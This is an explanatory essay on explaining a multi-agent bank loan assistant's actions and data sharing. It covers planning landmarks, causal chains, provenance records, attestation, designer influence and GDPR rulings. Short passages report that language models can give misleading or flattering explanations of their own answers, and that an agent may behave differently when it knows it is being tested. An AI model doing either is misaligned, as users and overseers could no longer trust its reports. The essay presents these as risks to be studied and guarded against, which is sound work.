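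A planner can explain what was done, how and why by using its planning model and an *execution history*, a list of the calls the assistant has made. Each entry is a triple ⟨*i*, φ, *o*⟩, where φ is the skill, *i* is the set of facts it took as input, and *o* is the set it produced. The wording of the explanations comes from templates and the skill developers' descriptions. The explanations therefore don't rely on a language model's account of its own work, which can be incomplete.

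The illustrative history below adds a second lender to the example from the last section. At the start, the assistant knows only the customer's email address and the loan amount. Both lenders need the same five inputs as the original loan skill. Lender A's system fails without returning a decision, and its specification allows no retries, so the assistant turns to lender B.

| Step | Call | Inputs | Outputs |
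|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up record by email | Email | Account number, income, credit score |
| 2 | Ask for a scan of her ID | None | ID scan |
| 3 | Read the scan | ID scan | Valid ID |
| 4 | Ask permission for lender A | None | Permission for A |
| 5 | Submit the request to lender A | The five loan inputs, permission for A | None |
| 6 | Ask permission for lender B | None | Permission for B |
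| 7 | Submit the request to lender B | The five loan inputs, permission for B | Loan processed |

### What did the assistant do?

The assistant answers this question with a summary made of *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. It could list all seven steps here, but real histories can be much longer and include steps that led nowhere.

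A planner can test whether a fact is a landmark by removing every action that produces it and checking whether the goal is still reachable. If the assistant had no way to learn the customer's income, it could not submit a request to either lender, so known(income) is a landmark. The same is true of her account number, credit score and valid ID. Permission for lender A is not a landmark in the original model, because the assistant could go to lender B instead.

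The assistant builds the summary in three stages:

1. It goes back to the original starting state. By the end of the conversation the goal is already true, so a search from that point would find nothing left to achieve.
2. It corrects the model with what it learned along the way. It adds the cannot_establish facts from failed calls and removes any actions that proved impossible.
3. It finds the landmarks, drops facts that exist only for the planner's bookkeeping, puts the rest in order and fits them into a template.

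Without the corrections to the model, a summary would contain little except the result, because a landmark has to appear in every plan and the planner's first plan for the loan had only one step.

In the two-lender example, the assistant adds a cannot_establish fact for lender A. Every remaining plan must go through lender B, so permission for lender B becomes a landmark. If the original model also let the customer type in a valid ID, and this proved impossible, the assistant would remove that action and the ID scan would become a landmark too.

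The summary might then read: "I found your account number, income and credit score, got a valid ID from your scan, and processed your loan request." The order comes from the model, not from the history, so the summary could mention the ID first even though the assistant found her income first. Sreedharan and colleagues plan to use the actual order in future. They don't say whether permissions count as bookkeeping, but the summary covers information the assistant gathered, so it may leave out the consent steps.

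The summary may also leave out the skills the assistant used. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) explains that a landmark can be a state that every plan must reach or an action that every plan must include. The bank assistant uses only facts as landmarks, so its summary lists what it learned but not which companies it contacted.

In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) tested whether people would choose landmarks when selecting facts for a summary. Participants read about a journey to the airport or a parcel delivery, then picked four of 13 facts to include. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the scenario. The remaining 41 chose landmarks in 125 of their 164 picks (76%), whereas random choices would have produced between 38% and 46%. People seem to find landmarks worth mentioning, although the study didn't ask what they would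 want to know about their personal data.

The same paper shows that a landmark summary may contain very little when there are many routes to a goal. It compared landmarks of the whole task with landmarks of the *policy* the system had chosen, which is its rule for what to do in each situation. In a standard set of planning problems called triangle tireworld, the policies covered 3,973 possible states on average. Not counting facts in the starting state or the goal, the policies had about six landmarks each, while the tasks had none. The bank assistant uses task landmarks, so its summaries could contain less as the bank adds lenders with different requirements.

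Landmarks can also explain why the assistant is stuck. If the bank has only one lender and the customer refuses to share her data with it, her permission is a landmark that no plan can reach. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) asked 39 people to choose between explanations of a failed delivery plan. Only two chose a list of three plans and how each failed. Twenty chose the unreachable landmark alone, and the other 17 chose the landmark with one failed plan as an example.

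### How did it get a piece of information?

To answer a "how" question, the assistant searches the history for the call that produced the fact. It then gives the developer's description of the skill and shows the inputs the skill used.

If the customer asks how the assistant got her credit score, the search finds step 1, which looked up her record using her email address. If she asks about her valid ID, it finds step 3, which used the scan. If she then asks how the assistant got the scan, the search finds step 2, where she supplied it. By repeating the question, she can trace any fact back to something she provided.

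When a fact appears twice in the history, perhaps because the user corrected her income, the planner's explanation should identify the call that supplied the figure the lender received. The paper's pseudocode searches from the beginning and returns the first match, so it could identify the source of the old figure instead.

An answer can also be correct without naming the company that operates a skill. The paper's sample specification describes the loan skill as "loan request process" and gives the software's location, but has no field for the skill's operator. A bank that used outside lenders would need to add the operator's name to each specification and include it in the answers.

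### Why did it need that information?

To answer a "why" question, a planner works in the other direction, following *causal links* from a fact towards the goal. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines a causal link as a fact, the action that makes it true (the producer) and another action that needs it as a precondition (the consumer). In the bank example, the customer's scan lets the assistant establish a valid ID, which lets it submit the loan request. Together, these links form a *causal chain* to the goal.

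To find the chain, the assistant keeps a set *R* of needed facts, which at first contains only the goal. It works backwards through the history. If a call produced something in *R*, the assistant removes the call's outputs from the set and adds its inputs:

*R*new = (*R* \ *o*) ∪ *i*.

The search skips any call that produced nothing in *R* and stops at the first remaining call that used the fact in question.

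Suppose the customer asks why the assistant needed a scan of her ID. The table shows the facts needed after each step of the search.

| Step examined | Did it contribute? | Facts still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of search | – | Loan processed |
| 7. Submit to lender B | Yes | Account number, income, credit score, valid ID, loan amount, permission for B |
| 6. Ask permission for B | Yes | Account number, income, credit score, valid ID, loan amount |
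| 5. Submit to lender A | No | No change |
| 4. Ask permission for A | No | No change |
| 3. Read the scan | Yes | Account number, income, credit score, loan amount, ID scan |

The search stops at step 3, because that call used the scan and supplied the valid ID. The assistant can answer with this step alone, "I used the scan to get a valid ID," or give the whole chain, adding that lender B needed the valid ID to process the loan.

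If the search continued, step 2 would remove the scan from the set. Step 1 would replace the account number, income and credit score with the email address. The set would then contain only the email address and the loan amount, the two facts the assistant knew at the start.

This procedure follows the paper's prose. The printed pseudocode uses a stricter test, in which a call counts only if its outputs include everything in *R*. After step 7, *R* contains six facts, and no single call in this history produces all six, so under the stricter test the set would never change again.

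*Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) uses similar reasoning in an assistant that helps people connect a home cinema. The goal is necessary by definition, and any step that supplies a fact to a necessary step is also necessary. If a user asks why she must plug a cable into the Blu-ray player, the assistant can answer by tracing the video signal through the amplifier to the television.

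A causal chain doesn't explain why the assistant changed its plan. The customer might ask why it used lender B and not lender A, a *contrastive* question, which compares what happened with an alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that answers such questions by showing two plans side by side and marking the actions that differ. Participants in its user study wanted deeper explanations, and the paper suggests adding the causal reasons for the differences. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) still lists changes of plan among the field's open questions. In this example, though, the cannot_establish fact for lender A contains the reason, so a template could turn it into an answer.

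### Tracing a decision back to its source

If lender B refuses the loan, the causal chain can show why the assistant contacted lender B, but not why lender B said no.

Sreedharan and colleagues propose *explanation chaining* for this, which they describe as work in progress. Each agent would have an "explain" function that scores the agent's inputs by how much they affected its output. The assistant would take the highest-scoring input and use the "how" method to find where it came from. It would repeat this until it reached something the user had provided.

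Suppose lender B's explanation gives the credit score a weight of 0.5, income 0.4, and everything else 0.1. The chain would run as follows:

1. The loan skill reports that the credit score affected its decision most.
2. The history shows that the score came from the record lookup in step 1.
3. The lookup used the customer's email address, which she had supplied, so the chain ends.

This could help her correct a mistake. If her email address is attached to another person's record, she can use the chain to find where the wrong score came from. With only the lender's explanation, she would know just that her score was too low.

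But the chain follows only the input with the highest weight, so it would leave out her income, which mattered nearly as much. She might spend months improving her credit score and then be refused again. The assistant could avoid this by following every input above a certain weight, though its answer would be longer. The chain also depends on the lender naming the right input, and the next section covers whether the customer can trust the lender to do that.

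### Do the answers show who has her data?

The summary and the causal chain justify the result, so they leave out anything the result didn't depend on. What they leave out can matter most for privacy. For example, Lender A received the customer's income in step 5 and may still have it, even though it didn't return a decision.

If she asks why the assistant needed her income, the search stops at step 7 and the answer is that lender B required it. That is true but omits lender A. Even if the search had continued, it would have skipped lender A because step 5 contributed nothing.

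The omission is larger if lender A also asked for her employer's name. Lender B doesn't need it, so it isn't a landmark and won't appear in the summary. If she asks why the assistant requested it, the search will reach the beginning of the history without finding a useful call that used it, and will return no answer. Correcting the model doesn't help, because the correction removes lender A from the remaining plans.

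Sreedharan and colleagues don't propose a question about recipients, but the same execution history could answer one. For a fact *f*, the assistant would list every skill that took it as input, whether or not the call helped:

Recipients(*f*) = {φ : ⟨*i*, φ, *o*⟩ is in the history and *f* ∈ *i*}.

The table compares the answers for the customer's income.

| Question | Calls the method looks for | Answer |
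|---|---|---|
| How did you get my income? | The call that produced it | The record lookup, using her email address |
| Why did you need my income? | The last useful call that took it as input | Lender B's loan request |
| Who received my income? | Every call that took it as input | Lender A and lender B |

This basic search misses information that the assistant derived from the original fact. If she asks who received her ID scan, the search finds only the skill that read the scan. To find the other recipients, the assistant can search forwards and keep a list of facts to track, starting with the ID scan. Step 3 uses the scan to produce the valid ID, so the assistant adds that to the list. It then finds that both lenders received the valid ID, in steps 5 and 7.

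The forward search can include too much. Because the loan decision also depends on the valid ID, the search would count anyone who later received the decision as a recipient of information derived from her scan. Listing direct recipients first, and recipients of derived information separately, would help.

Ordinary software could run these searches. De Silva describes a related system for AI workflows that stores a detailed record of each run and prepares a library of questions, each linked to a database query. A bank could link the question "Who received my income?" to a query in advance in the same way.

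The list would be complete only if the history recorded forwarded messages, previews and anything a skill read from shared memory, as well as declared inputs. Even then, the list would end at the lender's system.

Landmarks could also help the bank check for unnecessary sharing. If the assistant sent a fact that isn't a landmark, at least one plan could have reached the goal without it. For example, the assistant didn't need to send the employer's name, because it could have gone straight to lender B. The bank could run this check before sending anything and try the lender that needs less data first. However, the check relies on the lenders' declared inputs, so if both lenders asked for her employer's name, it would become a landmark even if neither had a good reason to want it.

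### Do explanations of plans help people?

Sreedharan and colleagues report no user study of their answers. Studies of similar explanations have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

Some studies support the general approach. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) found that people preferred explanations based on causal reasoning to those based on simpler rules of thumb. In a study described in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants judged whether a robot's route through a building was valid and as good as possible. They could ask for explanations that revealed map details they hadn't known, and most judged the route correctly. The second study is more relevant to privacy because it tested what people understood rather than which explanation they liked.

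Explanations don't always increase confidence, though. Bercher and colleagues randomly assigned 59 people to use their home-cinema assistant with or without two explanations of why a step was necessary. People who had seen the explanations rated their confidence in the finished setup at 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.66 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations appeared whether or not people wanted them, which some may have found annoying. The bank assistant explains steps only when asked, so it might do better.

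*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations from agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. The analysis covered 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some received full explanations, some shorter contrastive ones, and some none. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

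The contrastive explanations produced more trust than the full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5 for the robot. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. If so, the bank assistant should probably answer a "why" question with one step and give the full chain only on request.

But trust and confidence are poor measures of a privacy explanation. Some participants in the home-cinema study were certain their setup was right even though they had forgotten to connect some cables. Likewise, a customer might feel reassured by an answer that names only lender B. A complete list might make her trust the assistant less, which would be reasonable if she hadn't realised that lender A still had her income. A better test would be whether people can name every company that received a particular fact.

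Conversation may make explanations more pleasant to use without making people better at the task. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon when there wasn't time for everything. One group chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The other could ask questions in its own words, and language models translated between the user and the planning software. The conversational group found the explanations more helpful, but the two groups' average scores were nearly the same, at 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27.

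The language model interpreted the questions correctly in 91 of the 100 cases the researchers checked. Most of its mistakes led people to ask for clarification, but a similar mistake could be harder to notice in the bank assistant. If the assistant treated "Who has my income?" as a "why" question, it would name lender B, and the customer would have no sign that the list was incomplete.

According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), people tend to ask "why" about one part of a plan, and "how" or "what" about the whole plan. The bank assistant, however, interprets "how" as a question about one fact. A customer who asks "How did you get me this loan?" may want an explanation of the whole plan but receive only the name of the last skill and its inputs.

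She may also not know what to ask. In a pilot for the afternoon-planning study, people often struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues had a language model suggest some. In the main study, the conversational group took 62% of its questions from these suggestions. A customer who has never heard of lender A has little reason to ask whether it was told her income, so the assistant should offer the question "Who received my information?" alongside the loan decision.

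## Can any explanation reach inside a closed agent?

The planner can tell the bank's customer that it sent her details to lender B because lender B's skill processes loans. But its account of the skill comes from lender B's description, which it can't check against what the skill actually does. If lender B also used loan applications to target advertisements, the description "loan request process" would still be true, and the customer would get the same summary, causal chain and list of recipients.

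A plan therefore explains how the assistant combined its agents, but not what each agent did with the data. To learn more, the bank can ask the agent, keep better records, have someone check the agent's code, or rely on the law to compel an answer.

### Asking the agent

With the "explain" function described earlier, lender B would report which inputs affected its decision most. The bank can't check this report any more than it can check the decision. A lender that refused the customer because of her neighbourhood could blame her credit score.

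An honest lender might also give a wrong explanation if its agent uses a language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt such a model's explanations of its own answers. The model has no access to the internal processes that produced its answer. Asking it to explain can change the answer. And it may generate a coherent but misleading reason, for example because it tends to produce what people want to hear.

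*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, these explanations still help other models predict what the explained model will do. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two very small ones, were so misleading that every predicting model got the answer wrong. The models being explained had no commercial reason to mislead anyone, so these figures are a poor guide to explanations from a lender that has one.

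An outsider can test an explanation by changing one input and watching the result. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of a model that judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the model's judgement, an explanation that ignores that word is incomplete.

The bank could test lender B in a similar way, with the lender's agreement, by submitting invented applications that differ only in the credit score. If even an excellent score never turned a refusal into an acceptance, the bank would have reason to doubt that the score was the main cause. The test would also avoid sending the customer's data again. But a lender that knows it is being tested could treat the test applications differently, and its real decisions may use data that the bank never sent. The result can also mislead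 if the agent is erratic. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma can change a language model's output.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of information came from and which agents handled it. W3C PROV, a widely used standard for such records, describes entities (such as a credit score), activities (such as a database lookup), and agents (the people or programs responsible).

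In *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020) added provenance tracking to SHOP3, a planner that breaks a large task into smaller ones until each is a single action. While planning, SHOP3 records which earlier action made each precondition true, which part of the planning model justified each step, and which source supplied each fact. The system then turns these records into a PROV graph that runs from the sources to the goal.

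For each fact or action *m* in the graph, the system calculates *E*(*m*), a list of the sets of sources that would be enough to support it. Suppose the bank can get a credit score from its database or from the customer, but can get a valid ID only from a scan. Then

*E*(loan request) = {{database, scan}, {customer, scan}}.

To find out what happens without a group of sources *N*, the system removes every set that contains any of them:

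*E*(*m*)/*N* = {*S* ∈ *E*(*m*) : *S* ∩ *N* = ∅}.

The loan request is still possible without the database, because {customer, scan} remains. Removing the scan leaves no combination, so the scan is necessary. Friedman and colleagues conclude from an empty result that at least one member of *N* is necessary, but this holds only when *N* has a single member. For example, removing both the database and the customer also leaves no combination, although neither is necessary on its own.

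The system can also estimate how far to trust a plan. Someone rates each source from 0 to 1, and the system passes the ratings along the graph. A step that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their ratings, and a step with alternative inputs gets the highest. If the bank rated its database at 0.9 and the customer's memory of her score at 0.5, it could see how much a plan's rating would drop without the database.

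These methods can show whether a result depended on lender B, but the graph would show lender B only as a single point with a rating that someone else had chosen. The graph also describes planned actions, some of which may never happen, so it can't replace the execution history as evidence of what the assistant sent. It covers only the plan SHOP3 chose, so it can't explain why the planner rejected an alternative. Friedman and colleagues demonstrated the system on simple plans and warn that its display would not work well for plans with hundreds of steps.

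*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the same standard to agents that use language models. It records each tool an agent runs, the tool's inputs and outputs, and any language model call that informed it, including the prompt, the response and the model's name and settings. The team applied it to a metal-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which GPT-4o helps choose the settings for each layer. Because each choice influences the next, one mistake can affect the whole object. The records let a researcher trace a bad layer back to the decision, prompt and sensor data behind it.

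To use PROV-AGENT, developers add a line of code to each tool and wrap each connection to a language model. The laboratory can do this with its own agents, but the bank can't do it with lender B's. Lender B would have to install PROV-AGENT and share the results.

### Who wrote the record?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do. They distinguish records by how they came about, which helps show how much an explanation depends on the agent's word:

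| Kind of record | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software logs an event as it runs | The orchestrator sent her income to lender B |
| Inferred | A person or model works it out later | An analyst concludes that her credit score caused the refusal |
| Declared | The agent reports it about itself | Lender B reports that her credit score mattered most |

An explanation that combines all three can look equally reliable throughout, although declared records are the least reliable. The survey also distinguishes what influenced a decision from what justified it. For example, a wrong income figure could cause a refusal without justifying it.

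Even an instrumented record is only as trustworthy as the party that keeps it. The descriptions of the surveyed systems include no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes to the record. If the bank's assistant sent the customer's income to lender A by mistake, the bank could delete that entry from its own log.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should write the record instead. In its protocol, Sello, the assistant carries a permission token that contains its owner's public encryption key. When lender A receives a request, it writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and a *hash* of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't contain the data but can be checked by someone who has the original. The lender encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes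 it in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. If the customer is the owner, she can find lender A's receipt even if the bank's history omits lender A.

The design has a privacy drawback because it leaves the token's identifier and the signing service's key unencrypted. If she used one token for a lender and a clinic, an observer could see that the same unnamed person had dealt with both.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes another system, for cases where one company's agent passes work to another's. Each company signs a hash of whatever its agent releases, and both sign a record of the handover. If lender B passed her application to a fraud-checking firm, the record would show that both had agreed to the handover. If only the fraud checker signed, someone who stole its key could falsely claim that lender B had delegated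 work to it. Checking the records took about 5 milliseconds on average in a cloud test with 1,000 valid chains, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Getting services to cooperate is a bigger obstacle. Both proposals can show that a recorded transfer happened, but they can't rule out unrecorded ones. A lender that secretly sold her application would have no reason to sign a record of the sale. Figuera also acknowledges that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts, and that a service could collude with the assistant's operator. Liu and Yu add that a signature doesn't show whether an output was safe or followed any policy.

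### Checking the code

A lender that won't publish its code may still agree to let someone check it. *Remote attestation* lets the bank confirm from a distance which code is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that this area shields code and data even from the machine's owner.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how attestation works. The processor calculates a hash of the code and settings it has loaded. The bank sends a new random number so that the lender can't reuse an old answer. The processor then signs the hash and the number with a key that the bank can trace to the chip's manufacturer. A valid signature and the expected hash give the bank good evidence that the approved software started in a genuine protected environment, but the bank still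 has to trust the manufacturer.

But a matching hash doesn't show the bank that the code is harmless. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states the limit as "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". Someone also has to audit the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a way to do this without the lender revealing its code to the bank. An outside auditor inspects the code privately and publishes its findings with the code's hash. The bank then checks that the lender's attestation contains the same hash, so it knows it is dealing with the code the auditor inspected. A mathematical proof that a piece of code is safe would not be enough by itself, because the lender could be running different code.

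An audit of this kind could establish, for example, that the lender's program doesn't send applications to an advertising company. This is much stronger evidence than a description in an Agent Card. But the program presumably has to save the application somewhere, and an employee might later improperly export the saved records for marketing, even though the audited code had run as expected. The lender would also need a new audit whenever it changed the code. If the code includes a language model, the hash could cover the model too, but the auditor could not learn everything the model might write by reading its parameters.

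### Whose aims does the agent serve?

An agent can also give a true explanation that hides why its maker built it to behave as it does. A loan-comparison agent might recommend lender B because B has the lowest rate on its list. The customer may not know that the agent's maker left cheaper lenders off the list because they paid no commission.

Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, developed a method for explaining a designer's influence. In their example, a robot has to reach a flag, and its designer wants the person directing it to see advertisements along the way. The designer puts boxes in a passage so that the robot no longer fits, and turns the robot to face the route with the advertisements. The method produces an explanation in two parts:

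- The robot's part gives the facts that make its route the best one available. The robot is wide, and the passage between the boxes is narrow.
- The designer's part shows that every best route now serves the designer's goal, then looks for a change to the starting conditions that would have allowed a best route that doesn't. For example, the robot could have avoided the advertisements if the designer had left out the boxes.

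The researchers tested the explanations on 120 people, split into three equal groups. In six scenarios, a robot recommended a route with advertisements, and participants could accept it or choose another. They received a fixed payment, so watching advertisements lowered their hourly pay. In three of the scenarios, the robot could not travel one of the routes.

| Explanation | Chose the ad-free route (two options) | Chose the ad-free route (three options) | Chose the impassable route | Trust in robot | Trust in designer |
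|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.8% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Robot's part | 55.8% | 35.0% | 24.2% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both parts | 18.3% | 9.2% | 30.9% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

People who learned that the designer wanted them to watch advertisements were much less likely to avoid them, and they trusted the designer more. Their comments suggest that they understood the explanation but took the designer's goal as an instruction. One wrote that "it was the designer's wish that the robot passed the ads". Caglar and colleagues also think that a few seconds per advertisement was too little time to matter to people.

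A customer might react differently to a hidden commission that costs her hundreds of dollars, but the study gives no evidence that she would. If a bank discloses a commission, it should probably also tell her plainly that she can choose another lender.

The method needs a planning model of the robot, a model of what the user believes about the robot, a list of the conditions the designer could have changed, and a guess at the designer's goal. In the study, the researchers supplied the goal. For a closed agent, the bank would have to infer most of this information from the agent's behaviour. On 20 standard planning problems, the method took 8 to 76 seconds on average, compared with under half a second for an ordinary explanation of the same kind.

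The method may be more useful for examining the bank's own orchestrator, which already has a planning model. An auditor with access to that model could test whether every shortest plan leads to a lender the bank owns, and identify which of the bank's design choices cause this. Caglar and colleagues expect outsiders to build such a tool, since a designer with something to hide is unlikely to do so.

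### Compelling an explanation by law

None of these methods can force an unwilling lender to explain itself. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Legal scholars disagreed about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision or only a general account of how a system works. Sreedharan and colleagues cite Kaminski for the right to an explanation, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi for the view that this right may not cover the constraints of the underlying process.

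In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) largely resolved the dispute in favour of an explanation, in case C-203/22. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company responsible for the automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

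Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested telling the person to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. The loan applicant might be told, "We would have accepted you with an income of $60,000."

The Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) discusses what the ruling means for black-box models. A lender could produce an answer like the one about income by rerunning its model with different figures, even if nobody there understood how the model worked. That answer would help the applicant, but it might not always satisfy the court, because it may not describe the procedure "actually applied".

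The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or protected data about other people, must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An independent body can therefore examine information that the lender has withheld from both the bank and the customer, although this depends on the lender handing over accurate material.

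The duty can extend beyond the company the customer dealt with. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court's earlier SCHUFA ruling treated producing a credit score as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score. If lender B relied heavily on a score from another company's agent, that company might also owe the customer an explanation, though she would first have to learn that the company existed.

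The law is also slow. The Austrian customer won a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, then needed further proceedings to establish what the company had to tell him. Few people would go this far over a small contract. The right covers automated decisions with serious effects, such as a refused loan, so it may not help someone who wonders why her assistant chose a particular hotel.

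### Who answers for what agents share?

Two regulators addressed agents directly in early 2026. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic artificial intelligence* in February. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains legally responsible for the processing the agent carries out. For example, a bank would still be responsible for an improper disclosure if its assistant had chosen the recipient.

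Other companies' responsibilities depend on what they do. The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles it on a controller's behalf. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, a service that processes personal data to help an agent function will typically be a processor, while an exchange with another organisation's register may be between two controllers. On this reading, a company that scans IDs for the bank's assistant is probably a processor. A lender that makes its own loan decisions is more likely to be a controller, with its own duties to the customer.

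The UK's regulator, the ICO, reached similar conclusions in January. WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* reports its warning that each company's role is harder to determine when several supply parts of a system. The ICO also warned that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. A bank that collected data for "helping customers" could use that purpose to justify almost any transfer. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* adds that the ICO doubts whether end users can always be responsible for governing agents, so suppliers may have to build in controls before release.

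These documents don't make any agent inspectable. But they give the bank a reason to require records or audits in its contracts with lenders, since the bank may have to answer for its own decision to send them data.

### The case for keeping some things closed

Companies can have good reasons to keep some information private, and their agents can sometimes work together anyway. In *privacy-preserving multi-agent planning*, each agent divides its facts and actions into public and private ones. It shares a simplified description of its public actions, and the agents search for a joint plan. Each agent then fills in its own private steps.

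For example, a lender could declare that it needs five inputs and returns a decision, while keeping its fraud checks private. The bank's planner could then build a working plan without knowing how the lender detects fraud. The bank could likewise keep the customer's other accounts private.

Agents can give away private facts without stating them. *Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning with Provable Guarantees* (2018) distinguishes *weak privacy* from *strong privacy*. Under weak privacy, agents never explicitly communicate the names or values of private facts, or the names of private actions, but other agents may still be able to infer them. *Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (2021) defines strong privacy to mean that other agents can deduce only what follows from the public description, the public part of the plan and what they already know.

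If the lender's agent sends the bank two possible situations with identical public parts during the search, the bank can infer that they differ in some fact the lender is hiding, perhaps whether an application needs a manual review. The Secure-MAFS method prevents this by not sending a second situation that differs from the first only in its private part.

*Differentially Private Multi-Agent Planning for Logistic-like Problems* (2020) cites a theoretical result that, for a wide class of planning methods, strong privacy, efficiency and a guarantee of finding a plan whenever one exists are hard to combine. Planners work faster if they can estimate how far they are from the goal, but a good estimate may depend on private facts, and sharing it can reveal them.

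Researchers can measure such leaks by comparing an observer's uncertainty before and after planning. If the bank began with eight equally likely ideas about how the lender screens applications and could rule out all but two afterward, its uncertainty would fall from three bits to one, a leak of two bits. The 2018 paper instead specifies in advance what a method may reveal, so that researchers can prove the method reveals nothing more. It also covers groups of agents that pool what they learn, as two rival lenders might.

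These methods mainly protect the agents' owners from one another. If the lender needs the customer's income, the assistant still has to send it. One form of protection, *agent privacy*, prevents an agent from inferring that certain other agents exist. This could protect a lender's business relationships, but it could also hide a subcontractor that has the customer's data. A system could reasonably keep the lender's fraud checks secret while requiring the lender to name every company that receives personal data.

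Explanations need similar limits, because a fuller explanation for one person can disclose another's information. If lender B explained a refusal by showing the customer similar applicants who had defaulted, it might expose their finances to her. An explanation can also expose her own data. Suppose lender B's own records show that she once missed payments on a different loan, and it gives this as the reason for refusing her. If the explanation reaches her through the bank's assistant, the bank also learns about the missed payments. The assistant might then store this information in shared memory, where another lender's agent could receive it.

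The lender could encrypt the explanation so that only the customer could read it, as Sello does with receipts. The assistant then could not trace the reason back through its own records for her unless she shared the explanation with the bank.
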